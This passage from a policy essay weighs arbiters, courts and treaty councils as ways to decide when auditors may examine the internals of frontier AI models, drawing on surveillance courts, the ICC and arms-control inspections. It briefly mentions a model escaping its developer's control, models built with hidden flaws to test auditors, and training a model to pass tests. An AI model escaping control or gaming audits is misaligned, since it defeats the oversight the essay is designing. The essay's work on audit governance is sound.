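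However, appointers don't always get what they want. The World Bank's president nominates the members of the Inspection Panel and the Board appoints them, yet in the 1990s the panel kept recommending investigations that the Board then refused. Members served a single term and had no prospect of another job at the Bank, so they had little to lose by annoying it. Similarly, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* that auditors have a reason to do good work when a public body decides whether to hire them again. Renewable two-year terms, as on the EU panel, give experts a reason to please the Commission. That may do no harm if the Commission wants frank warnings, but a single longer term would be safer.

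### What an arbiter would do well and badly

An arbiter can be quick if the rules let one or three people act. The International Chamber of Commerce, which runs a large arbitration service, gives its emergency arbitrators 15 days to make an order. Such an arbitrator could tell a developer in the first day or two to preserve the model and its logs, then leave the harder decision about access to a fuller panel. The EU panel would take longer because it would need 31 votes from part-time experts of 37 nationalities, and its alert only starts another procedure. Giving experts security clearance in advance would also help, because an arbiter who has to apply for it before reading the evidence will miss any short deadline.

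An arbiter should be less prone to capture than an auditor chosen by the developer, provided the developer doesn't also choose the arbiter. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one panel member, and those two pick the chair. If audit disputes worked the same way, a large developer would appear repeatedly while each auditor appeared once or twice, so a chair who wanted future work would have a reason to favour the developer. Choosing arbiters from a public roster and paying them from a central fund removes most of that advantage.

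How easily politicians can block an arbiter depends on whether its rulings are binding. An official can easily block an advisory panel by not acting on its advice, as the World Bank's Board did until 1999. An arbiter whose rulings are enforceable under a contract is harder to block. A private American arbiter wouldn't exercise the president's power, so the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* presumably wouldn't let the president dismiss it. But no arbiter could have given ENISA access to Mythos while the American export order was in force.

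Ordinary arbitration provides little accountability. Hearings are usually private, and courts enforcing an award under the New York Convention consider matters such as whether the procedure was fair and whether the arbiter exceeded its powers, not whether the decision was right. Publishing reasons would let others criticise the rulings, but a useful explanation of why an auditor needed a model's activations may contain secrets. One solution would be to give a legislative committee the full reasons and publish a redacted version, with the arbiter rather than the developer deciding what to redact.

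One advantage of an arbiter over a public auditor is that its refusals are easier to trace. Each refusal leaves a written request, a ruling and an auditor with reason to object, so a later inquiry can count the refusals and compare them with what happened next. This only works if auditors file requests, and an auditor that depends on the developer for its next invitation may prefer not to.

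## A court-like body decides

A court-like body would do an arbiter's job under stricter rules. Its members are hard to dismiss and don't depend on anyone involved for their next job. It applies a legal standard that sets how strong the evidence must be, and it gives written reasons. It also hears from the party its order will bind, unless there is a good reason not to. Search warrants are the usual exception, because a suspect who knew about the search in advance could remove the evidence.

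Such a body can sit outside the ordinary courts. Britain's Judicial Commissioners, who approve warrants for spying, work in a separate office, but they are all current or former senior judges and apply a legal test.

### How strong must the evidence be?

American police need probable cause for a criminal search, meaning facts that make it reasonably likely they will find evidence of a crime. An auditor could rarely show that much about a model that no outsider has looked inside. American law sets a lower standard for officials who enforce safety rules.

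The lower standard comes from *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). Roland Camara refused to let San Francisco's housing inspectors into his apartment without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court held that the inspectors needed a warrant, but that they could get one without evidence about the condition of his apartment. The city only had to show that it had reasonable standards for choosing which homes to inspect, such as the type of building or the time since the last inspection, and that his apartment met them.

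*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied the same approach to workplaces. Bill Barlow, who ran an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, turned away a safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Court sided with him. It said an inspector can get a warrant either by presenting specific evidence of a violation or by showing that the business was chosen under a general enforcement plan drawn from neutral sources.

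Both routes would suit AI audits. An auditor could use a suspicious test result as grounds for white-box access. A regulator could also publish a plan to select one in five large models at random for two weeks of supervised white-box tests. The judge would then check only that the plan was reasonable and that the regulator had followed it, which requires no knowledge of activations.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a law that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, with up to six months in jail for refusing. The Court struck it down because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before complying. But it thought the city could fix this easily. An officer could issue a written demand without going to a judge, who would become involved only if the hotel objected. If the officer suspected that the hotel would tamper with the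 register, the officer could guard it until the hearing. In an AI version, the regulator would send the demand, the developer would have a few days to object, and a judge would hear only disputed requests. The model and its logs would stay frozen until the judge had ruled.

The government can inspect a few "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. AI development probably will not join that list soon, if ever. These limits do not apply to a private auditor working under contract, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government.

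European human rights law more readily allows a judge to review a search afterwards, provided the review is thorough. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), competition officials had searched a bakery company's offices without a judge's permission, then fined the company for not cooperating fully. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that later review can make up for a missing warrant, but only if the reviewing court considers the facts as well as the law, including whether the search was necessary and how far it went. The Czech courts had reviewed the fine without properly examining the reasons for the search, so the company won. The EU's courts use similar reasoning to let the European Commission inspect first and face court review later.

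Nobody can recall leaked weights, so later review is a reasonable safeguard for supervised access on the developer's own servers but a poor one for an order to hand over the weights. The standard of evidence could likewise be higher for riskier access. In the earlier illustration, supervised access was worth granting at a 2% chance of finding a serious problem, while riskier access needed a 10% chance.

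### Courts that have opened code

Judges have little experience with model weights, but they often oversee access to source code. In American patent cases, a company accused of infringement often has to show its code to the other side's experts. The federal court that covers Silicon Valley has a model order under which the experts read the code on a secured computer with no internet connection and can't copy it, apart from limited printouts. A very similar arrangement would work for many white-box audits.

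Courts have used these methods with AI companies in copyright cases. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results, apparently by accident. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, well before the court had settled who could see them. Six months later she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

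Courts sometimes order much wider disclosure. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court told the government to give Civio, a transparency group, the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for help with electricity bills. Civio had asked for the code in 2018. A seven-year wait is tolerable for a program the government is still using, but a frontier model would be obsolete well before the ruling.

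In July 2025, X announced that it had refused to give Paris prosecutors its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts. The prosecutors were investigating whether someone had manipulated the algorithm. X called the investigation political and said the experts it expected to do the analysis were hostile to it. Investigators searched its Paris offices the following February. The request came from prosecutors, so the refusal doesn't show how X would have treated a judge's order. But X would have had a weaker excuse for refusing if a judge had already ruled on its objection to the experts.

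None of these cases gave a safety auditor access to the internals of a frontier model. The most prominent recent proposal to involve a court in AI safety is Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October and deals with blocking models rather than examining them. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the US government could stop a model's release or use only over a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal judge, who would sit in Washington according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

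Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill doesn't mention the harm from not blocking the model. A judge who follows such a test to the letter would have the same bias against intervening as an official who fears blame only for acting.

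This test would be circular if applied to access, because the auditor would have to prove that the model was dangerous before getting access to look for the evidence. The law can reasonably require much more evidence to stop a product than to inspect it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its bill that overrides state laws, but that rewrite wouldn't change the test the judge applies.

### Two counts of the same court

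The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 members, all ordinary federal judges, for seven-year terms that PolicyRisk describes as non-renewable. One judge usually decides, with only the government present. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one.

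Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp, and one set of official figures supports them. The U.S. Department of Justice told Congress that in 2025 it filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified the orders in eight cases, or about 3%.

But the government has to send the court a proposed application at least seven days before the final one. If the judge objects to the proposal, the government can change it or drop it, and a count of final applications won't show the objection. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts from the proposals instead, and by its count the court changed or refused 39% of the requests for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025.

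| Requests for electronic surveillance or physical searches | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted without substantive change | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Refused in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Refused in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |

The court received 352 applications of all types in 2024. The modifications could mean a shorter period of surveillance, a new duty to report back, or stricter rules for handling the data. The count of modifications leaves out cases where the government added facts to its application because the judge had asked for them. A judge could limit white-box access in similar ways.

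In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve surveillance immediately, but must inform a judge at the time and apply to the court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance has to stop, and the government generally can't use what it collected.

### Britain's double lock

Under Britain's "double lock", a minister, or a chief officer for some police warrants, first decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews that decision, and the warrant normally can't take effect without the commissioner's approval.

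The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), published by the commissioners' own office, IPCO, records 13 refusals for the year. Commissioners refused one of 3,059 requests to intercept a target's communications and eight of 3,036 requests for targeted "equipment interference", which includes hacking into a phone or computer and is probably the nearest British equivalent to looking inside a model. In 93 cases they asked the applicant for clarification, and they approved most of those applications after the applicant explained or revised them.

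The office's staff, who aren't judges, also decide on requests for communications data, such as who called whom. In 2024 they rejected 65 of these outright and sent 29,129 back for more work, about 9% of all their decisions. The most common reason was that the applicant hadn't shown the data was necessary. Counting only rejections would miss nearly all of this scrutiny.

Urgent warrants can take effect before a commissioner has seen them. Under section 24 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the official who issued the warrant must tell a commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after it was issued to approve or refuse it. A commissioner who refuses can order material obtained under the warrant destroyed. In 2024, 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants were urgent, as were 565 of the 3,028 warrants for targeted equipment interference, or hacking. At almost one in five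 hacking warrants, the exception has become routine. An AI court that allowed urgent access would need to monitor how often auditors used it.

The commissioners have less protection than the American judges. The Prime Minister appoints them for renewable three-year terms, and IPCO (2025) announced that three had been reappointed. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants they review, also sets their office's budget, which fell by about 4% for 2025/26. None of this proves that the commissioners are lenient with ministers, but a single long term would be a better model.

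### Deference or careful applications?

An approval rate near 100% is equally consistent with a strict judge and a lazy one. A lazy judge approves requests without reading them. A strict judge might approve only requests with at least a 10% chance of finding a serious problem, but auditors will learn this and stop sending weaker requests, so the judge will still approve nearly everything that arrives.

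The time judges spend on each request gives a better indication. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, studied more than 33,000 search warrant applications from Utah. Judges eventually approved 98%, and more than 93% at the first attempt. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within a minute of opening it. Even after allowing for length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges probably hadn't read many of the approved applications carefully or in full. Utah's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods. An earlier study of 84 warrant proceedings, observed in the 1980s, found a median review time of just over two minutes.

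The surveillance court seems fairly careful by comparison, since it gets at least a week to review most proposals and changes a large share of them. But even a careful judge can be misled by what an applicant leaves out. The court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, including omitted facts that weakened the case for surveillance. He found them by checking the applications against FBI files that the judges hadn't seen. A court for AI audits would need someone to check a random sample of applications in the same way.

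Results can also show that a court approves requests too easily. If the standard is a 10% chance of finding a serious problem and 200 authorised inspections find only four, the judges have probably approved many requests that fell short, unless the inspectors are bad at their work. A high success rate is weaker evidence that the judges are applying the standard properly. If 50 requests each have a 50% chance of finding a problem and the other 150 have none, about 12.5% of the inspections will find one, which is above the standard even though most of the requests fell short of it.

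Researchers could test whether the judges defer to whoever requests access, which would be hard to do in a criminal court. Researchers already build models with hidden flaws to see whether auditors can find them. They could also write access requests about such models, some well founded and some exaggerated, and mix them in with real ones. If the judges approved the exaggerated requests as readily as the well-founded ones, that would be direct evidence of deference. Two judges could also decide the same request without conferring, which would show how much the decision depends on which judge is on duty.

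The Canadian Press (2026) reported that Canada's intelligence commissioner, who reviews whether ministers' reasons for authorising spy agencies' activities are reasonable, considered 14 authorisations in 2025. He approved 13 and partly approved the other. An AI court might have a similar caseload, which would be too small for anyone to infer much from its approval rate.

### The prosecutor who waited 508 days

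Surveillance judges work within one country. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, shows what happens when judges control an investigator whose work angers powerful states. If neither a state nor the UN Security Council has referred a situation to the court, the prosecutor needs approval from a Pre-Trial Chamber, normally of three judges, to open an investigation. Under Article 15 of the court's founding treaty, the judges must find that there is a "reasonable basis to proceed" and that the case appears to fall within the court's jurisdiction. The prosecutor has usually waited three to five months for an answer.

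| Situation | Request | Decision | Days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 26 November 2009 | 31 March 2010 | 125 | Approved |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 23 June 2011 | 3 October 2011 | 102 | Approved |
| Georgia | 13 October 2015 | 27 January 2016 | 106 | Approved |
| Burundi | Early September 2017 | 25 October 2017 | About 50 | Approved |
| Afghanistan | 20 November 2017 | 12 April 2019 | 508 | Refused |
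| Bangladesh and Myanmar | 4 July 2019 | 14 November 2019 | 133 | Approved |
| Philippines | 24 May 2021 | 15 September 2021 | 114 | Approved |

The judges had a reason to hurry because Burundi was leaving the court, and they decided two days before its departure took effect. A fixed deadline might speed up other decisions too. A request for access to one model should also be much simpler than a request about years of violence across a country. But METR's whole investigation at OpenAI, from arrival to publication, took four weeks.

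The Afghanistan request covered alleged crimes by the Taliban, Afghan forces, and American soldiers and CIA officers. In March 2019 the United States announced visa restrictions on court staff involved in investigating Americans, and in early April it revoked the prosecutor's visa. About a week later the judges refused her request. They agreed she had a reasonable basis to believe that crimes within the court's jurisdiction had taken place. But they held that an investigation wouldn't serve "the interests of justice", because so much time had passed, the political situation was unstable, and states were unlikely to cooperate.

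There is no proof that American pressure changed the judges' minds. But their reasoning rewarded states for obstruction, because refusing to help the prosecutor made an investigation less likely. By the same logic, a developer could defeat an access request by cooperating so little that the audit seemed unlikely to succeed.

In March 2020 the court's appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision and authorised the investigation themselves. They held that the lower judges should have considered only whether there was a reasonable factual basis and whether the court appeared to have jurisdiction. Including the appeal, the prosecutor had waited 836 days for authorisation. Three weeks later the Afghan government asked the prosecutor to defer to its own investigations, and the judges didn't let the prosecutor's investigation resume until October 2022.

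The judges made this mistake because a vague phrase let them base their decision on a political forecast instead of the evidence. A law on white-box access could avoid this by limiting what judges may consider to three questions: how strong the suspicion is, whether a less intrusive test would resolve it, and whether the proposed terms of access are secure. Vague criteria such as "the public interest" or "national competitiveness" would allow the same mistake. The law should also let auditors appeal, since the refusal in this case would have stood if the prosecutor had been unable to challenge it.

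### A court without judges

Governments can also stop a court by leaving its seats empty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body used to hear appeals in trade disputes between countries. It had seven members with four-year terms, and each appeal needed three of them. Every appointment required consensus among the WTO's member governments, so any one government could block it.

The United States began blocking appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in earnest in 2017. Under presidents of both parties, it complained that the body was exceeding its powers and missing its 90-day deadline for decisions. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a new appeal, and that member's term ended in November 2020. A country that loses at the first stage can now appeal to a body with no members, which lawyers call appealing "into the void", and the ruling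 against it then never becomes binding.

Some of the American complaints had merit, and other governments shared a few of them. But the complaints were about the institution, not the evidence in any particular dispute, so even countries with excellent cases lost their remedy. Some governments, including the EU and China, have since agreed to settle appeals by arbitration, but this helps only when both sides of a dispute have joined the agreement.

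To avoid a stalemate over appointments, an international court for AI audits could let judges stay on until their successors arrive, or let a majority of states fill a vacancy. For the American surveillance court, the Chief Justice can appoint a sitting judge without asking the Senate. This gives one person a great deal of influence over who sits on the court, but it makes a stalemate unlikely.

It would also help if access orders took effect by default when the court missed its deadline, because blocking appointments to the court would then no longer protect a developer. This default is reasonable for supervised access where the auditor has met some minimum standard of evidence, but it would be reckless for an order to hand over weights.

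### What judges would bring to an audit

Speed would depend mostly on how narrow the question was. British commissioners have to rule on urgent warrants within a few days, while the International Criminal Court takes months over broad questions. A standing AI court with judges on call could probably decide a well-drafted request within a week or two. If an appeal put the order on hold, the wait could easily grow to months. The law should set a short deadline for appeals too, and allow supervised work to begin while an appeal is pending.

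Judges with secure jobs are harder to capture than any of the candidates so far. A US federal judge has a salary for life and doesn't need a future job at an AI company. The president can't dismiss federal judges either, so they would avoid the problem that *Trump v. Slaughter* creates for regulators. A new agency staffed by "administrative judges" might not get the same protection, which is a good reason to borrow sitting judges, as the surveillance court does. Sitting judges could still come to favour the applicant if they heard from the same official every week and seldom from anyone else.

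Judges would need technical help. The surveillance court can appoint outside advisers, known as amici, but in 2024 it and its appeal court made only seven appointments. British commissioners can consult a Technology Advisory Panel of scientists and engineers, whose members also go on inspections at agencies such as MI5. An AI court would need advisers like these far more often, and they would come from the same small field as the experts on an arbitration panel, with the same conflicts of interest. But they would only advise, so if their advice were in writing and both sides could answer it, an adviser's bias would do less damage than an arbiter's.

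The application form could also help by requiring the auditor to name the suspected behaviour, the results that would confirm it or rule it out, and why more queries wouldn't be enough. A generalist can't design a probe for activations, but can notice when an auditor is unable to explain why more queries wouldn't be enough.

A judge should be able to order a developer to preserve its logs and model without hearing it first, because a developer that learns of a request can delete the logs or retrain the model. Once the evidence is safe, there is little reason to exclude the developer from the argument about access, since white-box work usually needs its servers and staff and it would find out anyway. The judge could still review the auditor's planned tests in private, so that nobody could train the model to pass them.

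When a judge hears only one side, the applicant must disclose facts that help its opponent. English courts insist on this when they let one company search another's premises without warning. They also require an independent lawyer to supervise the search, and the applicant must promise to pay damages if the court later finds that it should not have made the order. An auditor could accept the first two conditions, but the damages for leaked weights would bankrupt most auditors.

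British courts did not get that honesty from MI5 in the case of a man now known as Agent X. MI5 normally refuses to say whether anyone is its agent, but one of its officers told a BBC journalist that the man was. MI5 then told the courts that it had never departed from its policy. According to Parallel Parliament's *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025), the High Court concluded that this misled the judges, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the special advocates (security-cleared lawyers appointed to represent people excluded from secret hearings). IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct. The truth came out because the journalist had kept records of the conversations.

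In an audit, the developer holds the secrets, which is a reason to let the auditor hear and answer whatever the developer tells the judge about security. If the developer says its systems can't support supervised access, an engineer who has worked on them for a month is more likely than a judge to know whether that is true.

A court can be more accountable than an arbiter, because an appeal court can review whether the decision was right as well as whether the procedure was fair. If both sides can appeal, judges have to justify refusals as carefully as orders, which should keep them from favouring either side. Voters can't remove a judge for bad judgment, but that may be an advantage on a question this technical. Secrecy is the larger problem. The court could publish yearly figures, as the surveillance court does, provided it counted the first version of each request. Otherwise, it would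 appear never to refuse anyone because auditors had learned not to make requests it would refuse.

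## A treaty organisation's executive council decides

A court can order access only where its country's law applies. An American judge would struggle to make a Chinese developer open a model to foreign auditors, and no European judge could have set aside the export order that kept ENISA from accessing Mythos. A treaty could overcome both obstacles, because the governments that joined it would have promised to let inspectors in. Someone in the treaty organisation would still have to decide when to send inspectors, and in arms control an executive council often makes that decision.

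An executive council is a committee of member states that acts for all of them between their full conferences. The council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is typical. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, all member states meet in a yearly Conference, which elects 41 of them to the council for two years. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and countries with large chemical industries get some preference. The council answers to the Conference and supervises the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff who carry out inspections. Unlike the inspectors, who may not take instructions from any government, the council's members are themselves governments.

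No AI treaty has a council yet, so the evidence comes from draft texts and from arms control.

### Two drafts of an AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, has published two draft treaties. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and set up an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban. MIRI offers the text as an illustration and calls many of its numbers guesses.

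Under the draft's *Article X*, the agency could conduct a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site if it had credible information about dangerous AI activities. A member state could request one, or the council could propose one after reading an analysis by the agency's staff. A majority of the council would have to approve each inspection. The host country would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected country and the requesting country would have to accept the inspectors. No country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless a majority of the council changed the limit.

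The council's 15 members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected for two years. No member would have a veto, so eight votes should be enough for a decision, but two-thirds of the members, or ten, must be present to hold a vote. Any six members, such as the five permanent members and one ally, could therefore prevent a vote by staying away. The draft also sets no deadline for the vote and doesn't stop the accused country from voting on its own inspection, two problems that existing treaties have solved.

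The rule on accepting inspectors would also let a country reject everyone who knows how to work with activations, which could cause trouble. The chemical convention has a better rule, under which a state can object to an inspector in advance but can't remove anyone from the team once it has notice of an inspection.

The accused has much more power in MIRI's other draft, from November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and could later admit more. The 24-hour deadline and the limit of 20 a year are the same, but every inspection needs consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself or of a friend.

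Scher and colleagues propose this because they think no agreement can work without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if it suits their security. Each country would also run its own checks through its intelligence services, so neither would depend on the council to catch the other cheating. That may work for finding data centres, which use a lot of power and are hard to hide from satellites, but not for checking activations, which satellites can't see. Under the proposal, white-box access to an American or Chinese model would still depend on consent, as it does now, but from the government instead of the developer.

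### A site is not a model

Article X is about sites. Inspectors who found an undeclared data centre could presumably count the chips, but the article does not expressly allow them to query a model running there, read its activations or examine its weights.

Other parts of the first draft do allow access to models' internals without a council vote. Countries would have to report training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance. The agency could then ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), including that of the finished model. It could also require models from declared training to undergo tests, which its own officials would run at the agency's facilities or on chips it monitors.

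Oddly, these rules would require a developer that obeys the treaty to hand over its weights whenever the agency's staff asked, but the staff would need a council vote for a model that a developer had hidden. Even then, they would have a right to enter the building but no clear right to examine the model. Models from before the treaty also seem to fall outside these rules, unless someone trains them further in a declared run.

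A treaty meant to allow white-box audits would need a separate clause on models. The clause should cover any model the developer keeps or runs, wherever it is, and list the items inspectors may access, much as Charnock and colleagues do in their access levels. It should also forbid the developer from deleting, moving or retraining the model once someone files a request. Supervised work on the developer's own servers should be the normal method, because an agency that collected copies of every notable model's weights would be a very attractive target for thieves.

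### Who has to win the vote

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the executive council votes to stop it. Any member state can request an inspection of any place under another member's control. The OPCW's director-general checks that the request contains the required details, and preparations begin. The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to call the inspection off. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, and only if three-quarters of all its members, or at least 31 of 41, vote to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote.

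Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, an executive council votes on whether to approve an on-site inspection. The council has 51 members and must decide within 96 hours of receiving a request, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation set up to enforce the treaty. Approval requires at least 30 votes in favour. The two countries in the dispute can join the debate but can't vote.

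Suppose that a council of 41 is divided over an inspection, with 15 members for it, 14 against and 12 abstaining.

| Rule | What it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping vote, three-quarters of all members | 31 votes against to stop it | Goes ahead |
| Majority of votes cast | More votes for than against | Goes ahead, 15 to 14 |
| Approval vote, majority of all members | 21 votes for | Refused |
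| Approval vote, same proportion as 30 of 51 | 25 votes for (41 × 30/51 is about 24.1) | Refused |

The evidence and the opinions are the same in every row. An abstention helps the inspectors under a stopping vote and the accused under an approval vote that counts all members. Even if all 12 abstainers had voted against the inspection, there would have been only 26 votes against it, five short of the number needed to stop it. Governments often abstain to avoid offending a powerful country, so under an approval vote, such a country can block an inspection by making members uncomfortable about voting, without persuading anyone that the evidence is weak.

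Allocating seats by region widens the gap between the two councils. In the chemical council, the Western group has ten seats and all other states have 31. If the accused state is one of those 31, it can't vote, and the other 30 need at least one Western vote to stop an inspection. In the test-ban council, the three largest regional groups have ten, ten and nine seats. Their 29 votes are one too few to approve an inspection, so a request needs support from at least four of the six regions.

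Votes can be close. The Board of Governors of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, has 35 members and usually decides by a majority of votes cast. In June 2011 it voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find that Syria had broken its obligations by secretly building a reactor. The resolution would have failed if the rule had required a majority of all members, which is 18. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, also with 11 abstentions. That was a majority of all members, but less than the proportion required under the test-ban treaty, which would be 21 of 35.

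If inspections go ahead unless the council votes to stop them, it is easier to inspect on poor evidence, because 11 members can let a request through by not voting to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the main safeguard comes after the inspection, when the council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, considers making it pay some of the cost. The inspected state can also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and offer other ways to settle the concern. These safeguards would probably be enough for supervised access to a model, but not for an order to hand over its weights.

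Drafters should also be careful about leaving out the special voting rule for inspections. Where the chemical convention doesn't specify a majority, the council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members. If an AI treaty copied the council but not the inspection rule, approving an inspection would take 28 of 41 votes, which is stricter than anything in the table.

### A separate vote before drilling

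The test-ban treaty also has rules for escalation within a single inspection. Wherever possible, inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and go further only as they think necessary. They begin with methods such as photography, soil sampling and listening for aftershocks. Within 25 days of the inspection's approval, they send the council a progress report, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all council members (26) votes within 72 hours to end it. If it continues, inspectors can use ground-penetrating radar and similar equipment. Drilling for radioactive samples requires separate approval by 26 votes, also within 72 hours.

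The inspection begins only if the council votes to approve it, and continues unless the council votes to stop it. The most intrusive step needs another vote of approval. Within each stage, the inspectors choose their own methods.

This procedure would translate fairly well to AI models. The council could approve an inspection that began with queries and the developer's documents. After a progress report, the inspectors would get access to activations on the developer's servers unless 26 members objected. Taking a copy of the weights off site would need a new vote. By then the members would have some findings to read, and the inspectors would already be on site to notice if the developer started deleting things. The 25 days would have to be shortened, though, if the findings were to inform a release decision.

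Nobody has tested these rules in a real dispute. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

### The inspection nobody asks for

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the chemical convention came into force in 1997. The OPCW still stays ready for one, and its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) is one of the reports on the subject that member states have wanted since 2003.

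Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the OPCW was thought to have eliminated the programme by 2016, but investigators later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites that they linked to the programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question raised by Paul Walker of the environmental organisation Green Cross International, who asked why the United States hadn't requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to aim missiles at them.

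States probably avoid requesting inspections partly because they fear a clean result. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the bombed sites, the Barzah research centre, the previous November and reported nothing that broke the convention. Another such visit would mostly help the accused, since a government that trusts its own secret intelligence would gain little from it. The requesting state must also supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. It may face an inspection request in return, or a finding that it abused the procedure.

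States also have less confrontational options. They can ask the accused state for an explanation, which is due within ten days, and in Syria they relied on special missions with narrower mandates. Long disuse probably makes states more reluctant to request a challenge inspection. IAEA inspectors use complementary access so routinely that nobody treats a visit as a crisis, whereas a first challenge inspection after 29 years would look like a very serious accusation.

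A more favourable explanation is that the threat of an inspection deters cheating, so states rarely need to carry it out. That may be true of some countries, but the threat didn't deter Syria.

The convention's voting rule is about the best an inspector could hope for, because it makes an inspection request very hard to block. Yet no government is known to have made one, which is worrying for AI. The OPCW's own staff can't act in a government's place. Fernando Arias, its director-general at the time, told the council in a statement published by OPCW (2025) that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation". If an AI treaty worked the same way, an auditor who found something alarming in a model's reasoning would have to find a government willing to accuse another government.

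In the earlier illustration, discovery averted a loss of 100 and disclosure caused a loss of 10, so a request was worthwhile when the chance of finding a serious problem was above 10%. If the requesting government also expects diplomatic trouble equivalent to a loss of 30, it won't ask unless that chance is above 40%. Cases between 10% and 40% then go uninspected, although nobody has voted against inspecting them. MIRI's drafts are better here, since the council can act on its staff's analysis without waiting for a member state to complain.

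### North Korea, 1993

The IAEA can also start a "special inspection" without an accuser. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which proposes a similar body for AI, explains that the agency can do this when the information it has, including from routine inspections, isn't enough for it to do its job. The director-general asks the state for access. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can declare that access is essential and urgent, and call on the state to give it without delay.

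The best-known request was to North Korea, which had accepted IAEA inspections in April 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times and might therefore have much more. They wanted to visit two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from the process. North Korea said that these were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme.

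On 9 February 1993 the director-general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused. On 22 February the Board met behind closed doors and looked at American satellite photographs taken over several years. They showed that North Korea had built a waste site and then tried to hide it, partly by burying it. Three days later the Board called on North Korea to grant access within a month. On 12 March North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement that obliged it to accept inspections.

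On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council. That majority would have satisfied any of the rules in the table. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions, and even so China abstained. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

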